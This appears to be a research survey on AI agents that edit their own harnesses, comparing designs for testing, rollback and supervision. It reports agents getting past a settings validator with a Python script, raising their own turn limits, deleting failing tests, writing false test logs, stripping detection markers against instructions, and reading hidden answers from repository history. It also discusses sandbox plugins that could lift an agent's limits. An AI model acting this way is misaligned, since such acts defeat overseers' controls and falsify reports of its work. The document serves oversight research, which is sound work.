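| How the harness changed | Speed-up after four hours | Model cost per run |
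|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.44 | $23.22 |
| In advance, using other tasks | 1.28 | $24.56 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 1.54 | $12.98 |
| During the task (BOXBOX) | 1.70 | $16.43 |

The harness tuned in advance did worse than the one that never changed, and one of its failures shows why. During training, the tuning process had added a check that blocked the agent from submitting its work unless it had recorded evidence of a real speed-up. On one of the test tasks, the agent saved its evidence in the project's directory, but the check looked in the directory above. The check blocked 473 submissions over about 3 hours and 46 minutes, nearly the entire run, and the agent could not correct it. An agent that could edit its harness might have fixed the path in minutes, but it could also have deleted a check that correctly blocked it.

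In a BOXBOX run on a C compiler, the agent discovered partway through the task that it needed a better timing tool, which nobody would have known beforehand. It was trying to reduce the time the compiler took to process the code of SQLite, a widely used database. One change seemed to save 9.4%, but the difference almost disappeared when the agent alternated runs of the old and new compilers. At its next review, the agent added this alternating comparison to its timing tool, which it then used to reject several other changes that didn't help.

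In these tests, the method closest to replacement changed the harness between attempts. An outside program ended the agent's session, revised the harness, and started a new session on the same project. BOXBOX achieved a larger speed-up than this method, but it also cost more per run, and the two differ in several ways at once. Under the between-attempts method, the outside program decided when to make changes, and each new session began without the earlier conversation, so the agent sometimes had to repeat experiments. It was also a limited version of replacement, because the typical gap between attempts was 3.4 minutes, including the revision itself, which left little time for trials like those MOSS runs.

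Tan and colleagues separated some of these factors in a smaller test on 14 tasks. When reviews happened every 30 minutes instead of at the agent's request, the speed-up fell from 1.58 to 1.51 and the cost rose from $15.07 to $21.58. When the agent could choose the timing but could change only certain parts of the harness, the speed-up was 1.35. This suggests that being able to edit the whole harness contributed more to the speed-up than choosing when to review it. However, the sample is small, and neither variant put candidates through fuller tests before using them.

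A typical run had five reviews, which used about 2% of the four hours and 14% of the model cost. If an agent can find a useful improvement with that little time and money, waiting a day for a release looks hard to justify, at least when the agent is working alone in an isolated container and the worst outcome is a few hours of lost work. Tan and colleagues call BOXBOX a research prototype and say that production use would need additional sandboxing, access control and human oversight of harness changes before activation.

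### Changing one plugin at a time

Exo and BOXBOX swap the whole editable program even if the agent has changed only a few lines. DeepSeek Harness, a developer preview from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, divides the program into smaller pieces. Its models, tools, skills, storage, sandboxes and user interface are all plugins that a developer can exchange one by one. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026) reports that the software is open source and has a micro-kernel design, with a small central program and nearly everything else outside it. The central program, which comes from a framework called Cordis, loads and unloads the plugins and tracks the dependencies between them.

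To replace a plugin, Cordis first undoes what the old one had set up. If the office agent's message router were a plugin, it would have registered as the component that receives chat messages. Cordis would cancel that registration, load the new router, and let it register, while the search tool and the calendar kept running. Zhou and colleagues explain that developers or agents can also try a temporary plugin in memory and later save a successful combination as a preset. They suggest that an agent try a plugin within a session, and that a slower process test it on more cases before later sessions use it.

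Replacing one part of a running program raises problems that don't arise when the whole program restarts. Suppose the agent is halfway through a report when somebody installs a new search plugin that returns its results in a different format. The plugin that writes the report still expects the old format. Zhou and colleagues say that active tasks therefore have to remain bound to compatible versions. The old search plugin might have to keep running until the report is finished, while new tasks use its successor. If twenty plugins change at different times, two tasks on the same machine could be running on different combinations of versions, and perhaps nobody has tested either one.

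Replacing a plugin also erases whatever it held in memory, according to *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026), which describes Cordis. Data survives only if it was stored in another component that outlives the swap. For example, a router that was waiting for the second half of a long message would lose the first half. Erlang, a programming language with long-established support for replacing code in a running system, lets programmers write a function that converts the old version's data for the new one. The paper leaves a similar feature for Cordis to future work.

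A plugin design also leaves open which plugins the agent may replace. Exo keeps credentials, storage and control of the sandbox in its protected core, whereas DeepSeek lists storage and sandboxes among the replaceable parts. If the agent could replace the sandbox plugin, it could remove the limits on its own actions, and Cordis would carry out the swap smoothly without judging whether it should happen.

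### How much of this is replacement after all

Editing a live agent differs less from replacing it than it first appears. An Exo agent edits source files, but the edits have no effect until the guardian builds a new program and replaces the old one. BOXBOX keeps the old version ready until the new one has taken over. In both systems the agent proposes a change and something it is not supposed to be able to edit decides whether the change takes effect, which is the same arrangement that supporters of building on a copy want.

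They differ in how much has to happen between the proposal and the switch. Suppose the office agent rewrites its message router, and the new version starts normally but sends some replies to the wrong person. A design like MOSS would test the new router in its trial containers and ask the user before releasing it. Exo with its default guardian would put the router into service as soon as it had built, even if the agent was in the middle of a task, so it would first be tested when employees used it.

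Krentsel and colleagues expect future guardians to do more, such as having a model inspect the change, running trials in a separate copy of the environment, and asking a person to approve it. With those additions, Exo would do most of what MOSS does before a release, but with some of the delay and expense that Exo's designers wanted to avoid. They leave open how to match the amount of checking to the harm a bad change could do. A game-playing tool that attacks the wrong monster costs a few cents, so it can reasonably go live at once. A bad change to the router could disrupt everybody's messages, which would justify a few minutes of testing in a container first.

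## The case for limiting an agent's changes to notes, prompts and skills

A company that fears its agent will break the message router can forbid the agent to edit it. The agent may still learn from its work, but only by writing notes, prompts and skills for itself, while people write and release the program that runs it. If an employee complains that the agent writes dates in the American style, the agent saves a note and gets them right next time, without anyone having to build or release anything.

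### Why text looks safer than code

A bad note cannot by itself stop the harness from starting, because the harness treats notes as data and passes them to the model. Even if the agent writes nonsense, the program still runs and an employee can still reach it to report the problem. This avoids most of the fate-sharing that Exo's protected core is meant to prevent. A note can still cause such damage indirectly. For example, if an agent follows its own note to clear out old directories before each job, and its shell can write to the harness's files, it may delete them. Limiting the agent to text changes therefore works only if permissions also prevent it from changing the harness's files.

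Text is also easier for ordinary users to check. The employee who asked for different dates can read a one-line note and see whether it is right, but would struggle to review a dozen changed lines in a message router. Removing the note usually means deleting a line, without rebuilding an image or converting user state.

### How Hermes Agent learns

Hermes Agent is a coding and task agent from the AI company Nous Research. The company's documentation index, *Hermes Agent*, describes it as a self-improving agent with lasting memory and skills that it writes itself. Cai and colleagues classify it as able to change its skills and memory but not its harness.

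Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes a memory of two files that together hold only about a page of text. One is for the agent's notes on its environment (2,200 characters), and the other is for what it knows about the user (1,375 characters). When a file is full, new entries fail until the agent shortens or removes old ones. The software also scans each entry for signs of prompt injection or attempts to leak credentials.

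The harness copies both files into the model's standing instructions when a session starts and doesn't change that copy during the session. Nous Research did this so that the model provider can reuse the unchanged opening of the prompt, but it also works a little like replacement, because the current session keeps the old notes and the next one gets the new ones. The drawback is that a bad note stays in the prompt after somebody deletes it, until the user starts a new session, and a conversation on a chat service can run for weeks as a single session.

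According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent writes a skill when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, overcome an error, or been corrected by the user. It normally sees only a skill's name and a short description until it loads the skill. The agent can also revise and delete skills, as can a background review after a conversation. By default, none of these changes needs permission, but a user can turn on an approval step that holds each change until someone has seen the differences and accepted them.

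Even plain text edits can go wrong. Hermes once had a command for replacing a memory entry. Models used it to change a single phrase and erased every other fact in the entry. Nous Research removed the command. The company also warns that small models often tell the user they have saved something when they haven't.

The line between text and code is also blurred, because a Hermes skill can include scripts for the agent to run. Live-SWE-agent, a research system from 2025, relies on this kind of change, writing new tools during a task while its main loop stays fixed. A faulty script normally fails without taking down the harness, so scripts keep the main advantage of text. But an employee can no longer judge the change by reading a sentence. And if several agents share a skills folder that Hermes can write to, its edits reach all of them.

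### The Self-Healing Harness

Hermes's approval step depends on a person having time to read. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic alternative, which is a layer of software around an existing agent. The agent may write rules for itself, and the layer determines which ones are kept.

The system first has to detect that something is wrong. After every turn, the agent waits while a separate service scores its latest steps from 0 to 1 for progress and coherence. A low score alone is weak evidence of a problem, since the agent may only be partway through its job, so the system also tracks the best score so far. It reports a stall if the best score is below 0.5 and ten further scores haven't raised it by at least 0.02, and a regression if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best. After either report,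 it runs a more intensive check on the latest step, such as whether the agent called the right tool. If that check also finds a failure, the system saves the session as a test case.

Next, the system leaves a notice in a workspace outside the conversation. The agent opens the notice, reads the record of what went wrong, and writes a candidate rule. In Tayebati and colleagues' example, an agent that keeps applying destructive actions to the wrong file writes a rule to check the path first.

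The rule takes effect at once but remains provisional. To test it, the system replays up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions that scored well on at least some measures. Let Δⱼ(s) be the change in measure j when the agent repeats session s with the new rule. The system keeps the rule if

Δ(s) ≥ 0.05 on the target measure, for at least one failure s

Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 for every replayed session s and every measure j

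A rule that breaks the second condition is rejected however much it helps with the original failure.

When replay is impossible, the system tries the rule in the next three sessions and keeps it if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This forward trial gives much weaker evidence, because an improvement over three sessions may be luck and there are no protected cases to reveal harm elsewhere. A further check, the corpus guard, replays all the saved cases with all the accepted rules together.

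The agent cannot edit the scoring service, the admission test, the saved cases or the record of past decisions. Tayebati and colleagues assume it does not try to get around these limits. Their design also gives up one advantage of working on a copy, because the office agent would follow an untested rule with real employees while the trial was still going on.

### What the rules did

Tayebati and colleagues ran each of four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the system, making 16 pairs. The tasks came from AppWorld, Terminal-Bench, and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, which tests conversations in which an agent uses tools. Each agent attempted every task four times.

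The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system rejected 1,062. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those, about a quarter of all the rules that replay decided, the rule helped with the failure that prompted it but harmed something that used to work. Some of this apparent harm may be noise, since agents vary from run to run and nobody measured whether a second replay would give the same result. But the system probably missed other harmful rules, because each test had at most two protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was unavailable, the system rejected no rules.

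Average task scores were higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the gain was clearly distinguishable from chance in only two. In the larger of these two tests, AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Sixteen results in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, though the pairs share tasks and a single random seed. The system raised the total cost to 1.72 times the baseline and made runs between 1.7 and 7 times as long. No run had the agent keep all its rules without testing them, so the gains may come entirely from the rules and not from the testing.

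The rules also piled up. The table gives the system's advantage over the plain agent in each quarter of the AppWorld run.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average active rules, first to fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.031 | +0.001 | +0.040 | +0.018 | 10 to 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 | 13 to 70 |

By the end, the agent running on Luna was doing worse than if it had learned nothing, although each accepted rule had passed its own test. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention or contradicted one another, but they cannot tell which from their data. The corpus guard checks for a sharp drop on a saved case, so it could easily miss a slight decline spread over many tasks. Terra showed no such decline, and across the five runs with this kind of data, the trend was upward in three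 and downward in two.

### What text cannot repair

Cai and colleagues built MOSS because they think changes to text can fix too few problems. In their view, a note can change what the agent decides but not what the harness does on its behalf, so notes can't fix corrupted sessions, misrouted messages, or hooks (small functions that the harness runs automatically at set moments) that fire in the wrong order. The model may get no sign that anything happened.

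They also argue that text influences the model less over time, because the model has to reread every note on each turn and each one has less effect as others accumulate. Luna's decline is consistent with this. Hermes's limit of about a page reduces the problem for memory, but not for skills.

Cai and colleagues add that a code edit can achieve anything a prompt edit can. This is true but does little to settle the matter, because a code edit can also break the agent in more ways. They say that code faults make up a growing share of failures as harnesses become more complex, but they give no count.

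Cai and colleagues' own test is also a poor example of a fault that changes to text cannot fix. A one-line note asking the agent to run each lookup separately might have had much the same effect as MOSS's block on combined commands, though less reliably. They did not try such a note.

A defender of the text-only limit can accept that some faults lie in code and leave those to people. When the router misdelivers a reply, the office agent can collect the logs, describe the fault and suggest a change for a programmer to review and include in the next release. The employees have to wait, and the company needs a programmer. That seems reasonable for a router that handles everybody's messages, but it is harder to justify for a log tool that wastes money every night. Nous Research itself goes beyond text. Cai and colleagues list a 2026 companion project to Hermes that revises code as well as skills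 and prompts, and accepts a version only if it passes the full set of tests.

### How ordinary notes can do harm

Changes to text can also make an agent less safe, which is a more serious problem than the faults they can't fix. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own work. In one experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had found useful. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, was the same throughout.

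These notes came from ordinary bug fixing, and nobody had planted anything in them. A person checking them for errors might well have approved them all. The drop was measured against an agent with no notes, so part of it may come from having more text in the prompt. Even then, the result would be just as unwelcome to a company deciding whether to let its agent keep notes.

Accurate notes can also cause harm. In a customer service simulation, Shao and colleagues let an agent build up memories over 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to connect refunds with good ratings. The record of that conversation was true, but someone reading only that record would not have seen the lesson the agent drew from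 it. This was one simulation with a small test set, so the timing means little, but it shows how a single entry can matter.

They also wrote 40 case histories by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had worked well. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. The models never did this without the histories. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. Because they designed the histories to mislead, the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary memories would have the same effect.

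Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Skills that contain scripts bring further risks. In 25 cases, Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar task with a security trap, such as unpacking an archive whose file names point outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that rate to 69.0%.

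All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The Self-Healing Harness might not have caught the problem, though, because its 2026 tests measured how well agents did their tasks, which SE-Agent's notes were meant to improve. Tayebati and colleagues say their system could also score safety, but they did not test this.

### What an earlier approval still covers

New text can also change how an agent uses permissions it already has. Suppose an employee lets the office agent email customers, and for three months it sends only delivery dates. The agent then writes a skill for answering complaints, with an instruction to attach the customer's full order history. The access key and the permission haven't changed, but the agent now uses them for something the employee never considered.

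In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on broad permission given in advance. They want a system to decide whether to allow each tool call, taking into account whose authority the agent is using and what content led to the action, including entries in its memory. Such a check could stop the order history from being sent out if somebody had thought to write a rule about attachments. The company could also tie the approval to the exact skills and prompts in force when the employee gave it, so that a new skill would need a new approval. The agent would then have to wait for a person after every lesson it learned, which would remove much of the convenience of learning through text.

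## Whether an agent can recover from a faulty change to itself

Because of fate-sharing, an agent that makes a faulty change to its own harness may also lose the means of repairing it, even if the repair is a single line that it could easily have written before the change. What it can still do depends on which part it broke. If the fault is in the start-up code, nothing runs after the next restart. If it is in the tool runner, the part of the harness that carries out commands, the model can still answer messages and may diagnose the fault correctly, but it cannot edit the file. If the agent entered a wrong model name in its settings, the harness starts and receives messages but has no model to send them to.

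Settings are a particular risk for a company that limits its agent to editing text. The harness passes a note to the model without interpreting it, but it has to read and accept the settings file before it can start. According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and probes*, a running instance ignores an invalid edit to the file and keeps its current settings, but an instance that is starting up refuses to run with the invalid file. A bad edit can therefore have no effect for days and then prevent the agent from starting when the machine restarts.

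### Agents that disabled themselves

The fullest account of an agent disabling its own installation is *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, an undated blog post in the voice of an OpenClaw agent. The gateway is OpenClaw's main process, which connects its agents to chat services. A user, P, asked the agent on Telegram to send a link to a WhatsApp group. OpenClaw blocked the message, and after several failed workarounds the agent looked for a setting that would allow it. The settings tool rejected the change as invalid. The agent then used a Python script to write the change directly into the settings file and restarted the gateway, which failed to start properly.

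P ran OpenClaw's repair command, which removed the bad entry, which had been in the wrong place in the file. The gateway started but crashed again after about three seconds because the entry was back. According to the post, a session still held the wrong settings and had written them back. P then stopped the gateway completely, deleted the entry's eleven lines in a text editor and started the gateway again. Two days earlier, according to the post, the agent had edited OpenClaw's program files while debugging and taken down every agent on the installation.

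If the explanation is right, an outside repair may fail unless the broken program stops first. But the explanation comes from the agent that caused the fault, and nobody else has confirmed the story.

SynapseAI, a website that collects fixes for agent errors, summarises two similar reports from OpenClaw's issue tracker. The first summary, *Invalid config key in config.patch crashes gateway on every restart (no validation)*, describes a settings tool that saved an unknown entry without checking it. The gateway then crashed at every start until someone edited the file by hand. In the second, *Bug* (March 2026), a user asked an agent to set up a new model provider. The agent wrote the settings, which restarted the gateway and killed the agent while the request was still in the queue. The new instance picked up the request and did the same, so the cycle repeated. A supervisor that checked only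 whether the gateway could start might have missed this loop.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files while running in Codex. Most commonly, this happened when Codex had full access and no sandbox, and the model tried to redirect the variable that names the user's home folder to a temporary directory but deleted the real home folder by mistake. Programs like Codex often keep their settings and login details in that folder, so the deletion could also disable the agent, but Sottiaux does not say whether it did.

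No public case of an agent disabling its own installation appears to have both full logs and independent confirmation. The existing accounts make the danger plausible but don't show how common it is.

OpenClaw's agents can now use the settings tools to change only a few prompt, model and mention settings, according to a security advisory from GitHub (2026). That restriction would not by itself stop a Python script from editing the settings file directly. And because agents can still change some model settings, an agent might cut itself off by choosing a model that doesn't exist.

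### Crashes, hangs and quiet failures

A crash is the easiest failure to detect, because the operating system can notify the supervisor that the process has ended. Restarting the process helps if the cause was temporary. If the new code is at fault, the supervisor needs an earlier version to start instead.

A hang is harder to detect, because the process still exists but makes no progress. The supervisor has to check whether the process responds within a set time. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes an observer that kills the gateway if its main thread makes no progress for five minutes. Ordinary stalls can last tens of seconds, so a much shorter limit might kill healthy instances. The observer ends the process by force because a frozen thread cannot respond to a shutdown request.

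The observer runs in the same process as the code it watches, so an agent that can edit the whole program can break the observer too. Something outside that process still has to restart the gateway after it is killed. If new code caused the hang, the restarted gateway may hang again.

In a quiet failure, the program runs normally but does its work worse or leaves some of it undone. Kaxo's *OpenClaw in Production* describes an agent whose heartbeat, a regular background run, stopped without an error or a warning in the logs. Finding the cause, a single missing file, took about four hours and a file-by-file comparison with a working agent. A supervisor that only checks whether the gateway responds cannot detect this kind of failure. It would have to give the agent a task with a known right answer, or rely on a complaint from someone who noticed that the work had stopped.

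### How MOSS decides whether to keep a new version

MOSS's supervisor runs health checks when it switches from image 41 to image 42. When the user approves the new version, the gateway writes a swap request to a file. The supervisor looks for this file every two seconds. When it finds the file, it restarts the container from image 42 and tests the new instance every five seconds during a 90-second window.

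A test passes if the container is running, its latest heartbeat (a regular signal that it is still working) is no more than 30 seconds old, and two status commands succeed. Three passes in a row commit the swap. If the time window ends before that, the supervisor rolls back the swap.

Cai and colleagues do not say exactly when the first test takes place. If it comes five seconds after the window opens, there are 18 tests, and the protocol gives these results:

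| Candidate | Tests passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Works at once | At 5, 10 and 15 seconds | Commit at 15 seconds |
| Needs 42 seconds to load | At 45, 50 and 55 seconds | Commit at 55 seconds |
| Works, but needs 83 seconds to load | At 85 and 90 seconds | Rollback at 90 seconds |
| Never starts | None | Rollback at 90 seconds |
| Crashes for good after 12 seconds | At 5 and 10 seconds | Rollback at 90 seconds |
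| Crashes after 40 seconds | At 5, 10 and 15 seconds | Commit at 15 seconds |
| Crashes after ten minutes | At 5, 10 and 15 seconds | Commit at 15 seconds |

A dead candidate therefore leaves the office without an agent for at least a minute and a half, plus the time to stop and start containers, which Cai and colleagues do not report. They describe no way for the supervisor to stop waiting early. The protocol can also reject a healthy version that starts slowly, for example because it has to convert eight months of conversations to a new format.

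The last two rows show a more serious weakness. A candidate has 90 seconds to pass three tests, and the supervisor stops observing it once it passes. A program that crashes after 40 seconds has by then been in service for 25 seconds. The supervisor could catch this crash by continuing to test for the full 90 seconds while the new version served users, which would not lengthen the interruption for a good candidate. BOXBOX goes further and treats a new version as provisional until the agent's next review.

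The heartbeat check adds little protection against an early hang. A candidate that recorded one heartbeat at the start and then froze would pass this check for the next 30 seconds, which is long enough to run all three tests. Only the two status commands could detect the hang, and whether they would depends on which part of the program had frozen.

If the supervisor rolls back, it takes the name of the old image from a separate record of the last version known to work, because an outdated swap request could name a faulty image and trap the system in a loop of failed rollbacks. Cai and colleagues do not say when the supervisor updates this record. If it does so at the commit, a version that passed for 15 seconds becomes the one to return to after the next failed update.

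After the commit, the agent and the program that manages MOSS's repairs can again fail together. Both run in the same container, so a crash ten minutes later would stop both. Seven of MOSS's nine commands also go through the gateway in that container, and none of the nine restores an earlier version. Image 41 may still be on the machine, but somebody would have to log in to the host and start it by hand.

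Cai and colleagues report one swap, which succeeded. They didn't test rollback, so the timings above follow from their description of the protocol, not from measurements.

### Why MOSS does not run two versions side by side

A blue-green or canary release would keep the old version ready while engineers watched the new one, but Cai and colleagues rejected both because of the user state. If the office ran images 41 and 42 together on the same user-state disk, they might answer the same message twice or overwrite each other's notes. If each image had its own copy, the copies would diverge as employees wrote to one or the other, and somebody would have to merge them afterward. Sticky-session routing, which always sends a given conversation to the same version, could avoid some of these conflicts. But the agent's memory spans conversations, so a fact that image 42 learned from one employee would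 be missing when another employee asked image 41 about it.

This is a good reason not to let two versions serve users at once, but it doesn't rule out a rehearsal. MOSS's trial containers run without user state, so a candidate can pass its trials and still fail with real data. Cai and colleagues give this as a reason why rollback is essential. OpenClaw's own updater, which installs new releases, tests them under more realistic conditions. While the old gateway keeps serving, the updater starts the new version in isolation with copied settings and snapshots of the databases. Any conversion of stored data runs first on the copies. A similar step in MOSS could reveal a slow start or a damaged conversation store before the office lost its agent.

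A rehearsal would still miss faults that appear only with real traffic. Even after the new release goes into service, OpenClaw verifies it without running the model. It checks the version number, the plugins and the chat connections, so a release that made the agent slightly worse at understanding requests would pass.

### What Exo's proof leaves open

Exo approaches recovery by protecting the records an agent would need to repair itself. The proof that its history survives any number of edits does not depend on what the edits contain, so it holds even for a disastrous edit.

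The proof also holds when a new policy goes into an endless loop, because H(dₜ₊₁) equals H(dₜ) and the history remains intact even though the agent does no work. A new policy takes effect only if the running one requests it, which a hung policy cannot do. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper's appendix and say that something independent must have the authority to stop a hung program and start a fallback. They do not describe how Exo would detect the hang or choose the fallback.

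An agent can get stuck even without a hang. With the default guardian, a policy that builds correctly but drops every tool call would go into service. The agent could then read its complete history and work out what had gone wrong, but it couldn't call the tool that requests the earlier version.

Once something outside has restored a working policy, Exo's design has an advantage over MOSS's because it can return the policy, the agent's memory and the sandbox to earlier states separately. However, a snapshot of a Docker container, the most common kind, leaves out whatever its processes held in RAM and any source files shared from the host. A calculation that was halfway through when the policy failed would have to start again.

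The outside authority can be another agent. After an update fails in an interactive session, OpenClaw starts a different coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, and gives it the record of the failure. The new agent doesn't depend on the broken gateway, so it can still read files and run commands. During the updater's own repair attempts, the repairing agent cannot start or stop the gateway, and the updater does that after each attempt. This makes the two agents much less likely to fail together, but both would still fail if they kept their login details in the same home folder and one of them deleted that folder.

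### What rollback does not undo

Restoring the old program may be easier than undoing the effects of the faulty one. If image 42 sent replies to the wrong people for ten minutes, going back to image 41 will fix delivery of later messages, but those people will already have read the replies.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by how far its harness can undo them. L3M is a runtime for agents that researchers at Amazon wrote in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove properties of their code.

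| Class | What the harness can restore | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing has changed | Reading a project file |
| Reversible | The earlier state | Changing a file in the agent's own folders |
| Agent-reversible | The agent's own state, though others may have seen the change | Recording a change on a local branch of the code |
| Irreversible | No guarantee | Sending code to another server, or running a shell command |

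A tool that can take several kinds of action is classed by the least reversible of them. A shell command counts as irreversible because the harness has no general way to undo its effects. This is awkward for coding agents, which do much of their work through a shell, so L3M encourages its agents to use narrower tools, such as one that only changes files.

The file tool saves a file's old contents before each write, so L3M can put them back if the agent returns to an earlier turn. Eisenach and colleagues prove that the restored file matches the original if the storage system returns what it stored. The saved contents last only until that system's routine clean-up. L3M also lets agents take some irreversible actions without review if a person has already limited what they can affect, for example to certain servers. Such limits reduce how far damage can spread but don't make it easier to undo.

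After a crash, an agent may also not know what needs undoing. Suppose the office agent orders printer paper and its new harness crashes before recording the supplier's confirmation. If the restarted agent orders again, the office may get two deliveries, and if it doesn't, the office may get none. L3M records each action before starting it, so the next process can see that an order was under way but not whether it went through. OpenClaw has the same limitation. It prompts a restarted agent to check the current state of its work before repeating anything, but according to its documentation, "effects are not guaranteed exactly once".

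User state is the hardest case, because a system that carries it into the new version also carries any damage back to the old one. MOSS attaches the same disk to each version it puts into service. If image 42 mixed up two employees' conversations before failing its tests, image 41 would start with them still mixed up. Cai and colleagues do not describe taking a snapshot of the disk before the swap.

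OpenClaw's updater sometimes refuses to roll back for this reason. Before restoring the previous release, it checks whether the update changed the settings or the version numbers of the database formats. If either has changed, it keeps the new release and tries to repair it, since an old program may misread or damage data in a newer format. The refusal prevents that harm but leaves the office with a release that has just failed verification. The check also doesn't cover the databases' contents, so a new version could write false memories in the old format and the updater would treat the data as unchanged.

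Exo keeps earlier versions of the agent's memory, so somebody could restore the one from before the fault after working out when the damage began. If a faulty version had been running for three days, restoring the older memory would also remove three days of useful notes, unless somebody sorted the good entries from the bad. Notes and skills can also cause faults without any change to the program. The customer service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds would have kept giving them on any version of its harness that read the same memory.

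### The experiment nobody has run

Engineers test recovery by fault injection, which means breaking a system on purpose to see what happens. Krentsel and colleagues had Exo diagnose faults planted in other services, but they report no test with faults planted in Exo itself. The robot-skill study tested whether a gate would reject twelve deliberately spoiled candidates, which provides little evidence of how an agent recovers from a fault that gets through.

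A useful experiment would test the same agent and model under three arrangements: replacement on a separate copy, live editing around a protected core, and changes to text only. The researchers would plant the same faults in each, except where an arrangement rules them out. Some faults should stop the agent at once, such as an error in the start-up code or an invalid setting. Others should appear later, such as a hang after ten minutes or a router that occasionally misdirects a reply. A few should damage the agent's memory or change its format, so that restoring the old program isn't enough.

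The main measure would be how often the agent returns to correct work without human help. The researchers should also record how long the agent was unavailable to users, how many wrong messages it sent, how much data it lost, and how often the supervisor rejected a healthy version. They would need to repeat each fault many times, because agents vary from run to run. They should also introduce faults into the supervisor and the guardian, since a bug in either could block recovery under any arrangement.

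Tests with planted faults would show which design recovers from which kind of failure, but not how often agents cause each kind. Measuring that would require letting agents edit their own harnesses for several months and logging every fault they introduced. If most of those faults stopped the agent from starting, a simple supervisor that restores an earlier image could recover from most of them, and live editing would look much safer than its critics fear. If most left the agent running with no obvious failure, health checks like MOSS's would rarely trigger a rollback, and users would depend on the tests before release.

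## Whether an agent can alter the tests and permissions that govern it

Tests before release protect users only if the agent being tested cannot change the tests. Suppose the office agent's message router passes 17 of its 20 tests. One candidate version fixes a fault and passes 18. Another only deletes the three failing tests, so it passes 17 out of 17. A process that keeps the candidate with the highest pass rate will choose the second, although its router has not improved.

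Let J be the assessment and τ the record of a run, as before. If a candidate replaces J with J′, the change in its score has two parts:

y′ − y = [J(τ′) − J(τ)] + [J′(τ′) − J(τ′)]

The first bracket is the candidate's gain under the old assessment, and the second is its gain from changing the assessment. For the candidate that deleted the tests, the first is 0 and the second is 0.15. The selection process uses only the total, so both kinds of gain count equally.

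This can happen without the agent intending it. The agent might delete the tests because it thinks they are out of date. If the process keeps the highest-scoring candidates, such edits will tend to survive, whatever the reason for them.

Limits on time and spending are open to the same pressure, because an agent with more of either will usually solve more tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model rewrote the harness of a coding agent limited to 12 turns per task. The limit was in a file the model could edit, and with no restrictions on its changes, the model raised it to 28. The agent then solved 17 of 40 new tasks, up from 2, while its average use of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) rose from about 115,000 to 452,000 per task.

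The rewrite changed other things too, so the higher limit doesn't explain the whole gain, and the extra solutions were real. But if a company had set the limit to control its bill, this apparent improvement would have removed that control. The higher limit was also largely unnecessary, since a more restricted procedure kept the 12-turn limit and solved 16 of the 40 tasks with about 47,000 tokens each. During that procedure, the model proposed a limit of 18, but an outside check rejected it because it exceeded a cap on tokens and lowered the score on validation tasks.

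An approval rule could be lost in the same way. If the office agent has to ask before it emails a customer, a candidate that emails without asking will finish more jobs on time.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers

Sakana AI reports that agents in the DGM sometimes claimed to have used tools they had not used. In one case, the agent did not change the tests, but it never ran them either, and it wrote a false log in which they all passed. The log became part of the model's input, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

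The researchers tried to fix this with more self-improvement. They wrote a scoring function that used special markers to detect invented tool use, and asked the DGM to raise its score. In many runs the agent proposed real fixes. In some it removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the function could no longer detect invented tool use and scored these versions as successful, one of them perfectly.

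Protecting the scoring function's file would not have prevented this, because the agent's own code could change the result by removing markers that the function depended on. Builders therefore also have to protect the route evidence takes to the scorer, for example by having a program outside the agent record each tool call.

The researchers caught the cheating quickly using the DGM's archive of changes, but Sakana AI says that preventing such attempts needs more work. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

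A record of changes helps only if the agent cannot edit it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of commercial coding harnesses that found agents could alter or delete their own local logs. They recommend storing append-only logs outside the sandbox.

### Answers left in the agent's copy

An agent can also defeat a test by reading the answers. Roesner and Kohno found such a leak in Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM in which one agent rewrites the instructions of another and can also rewrite its own. For each programming exercise, the system gave the agent a copy of a code repository, reset to a version without the solution or the hidden tests. But the copy still included the repository's history, which contained both. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them.

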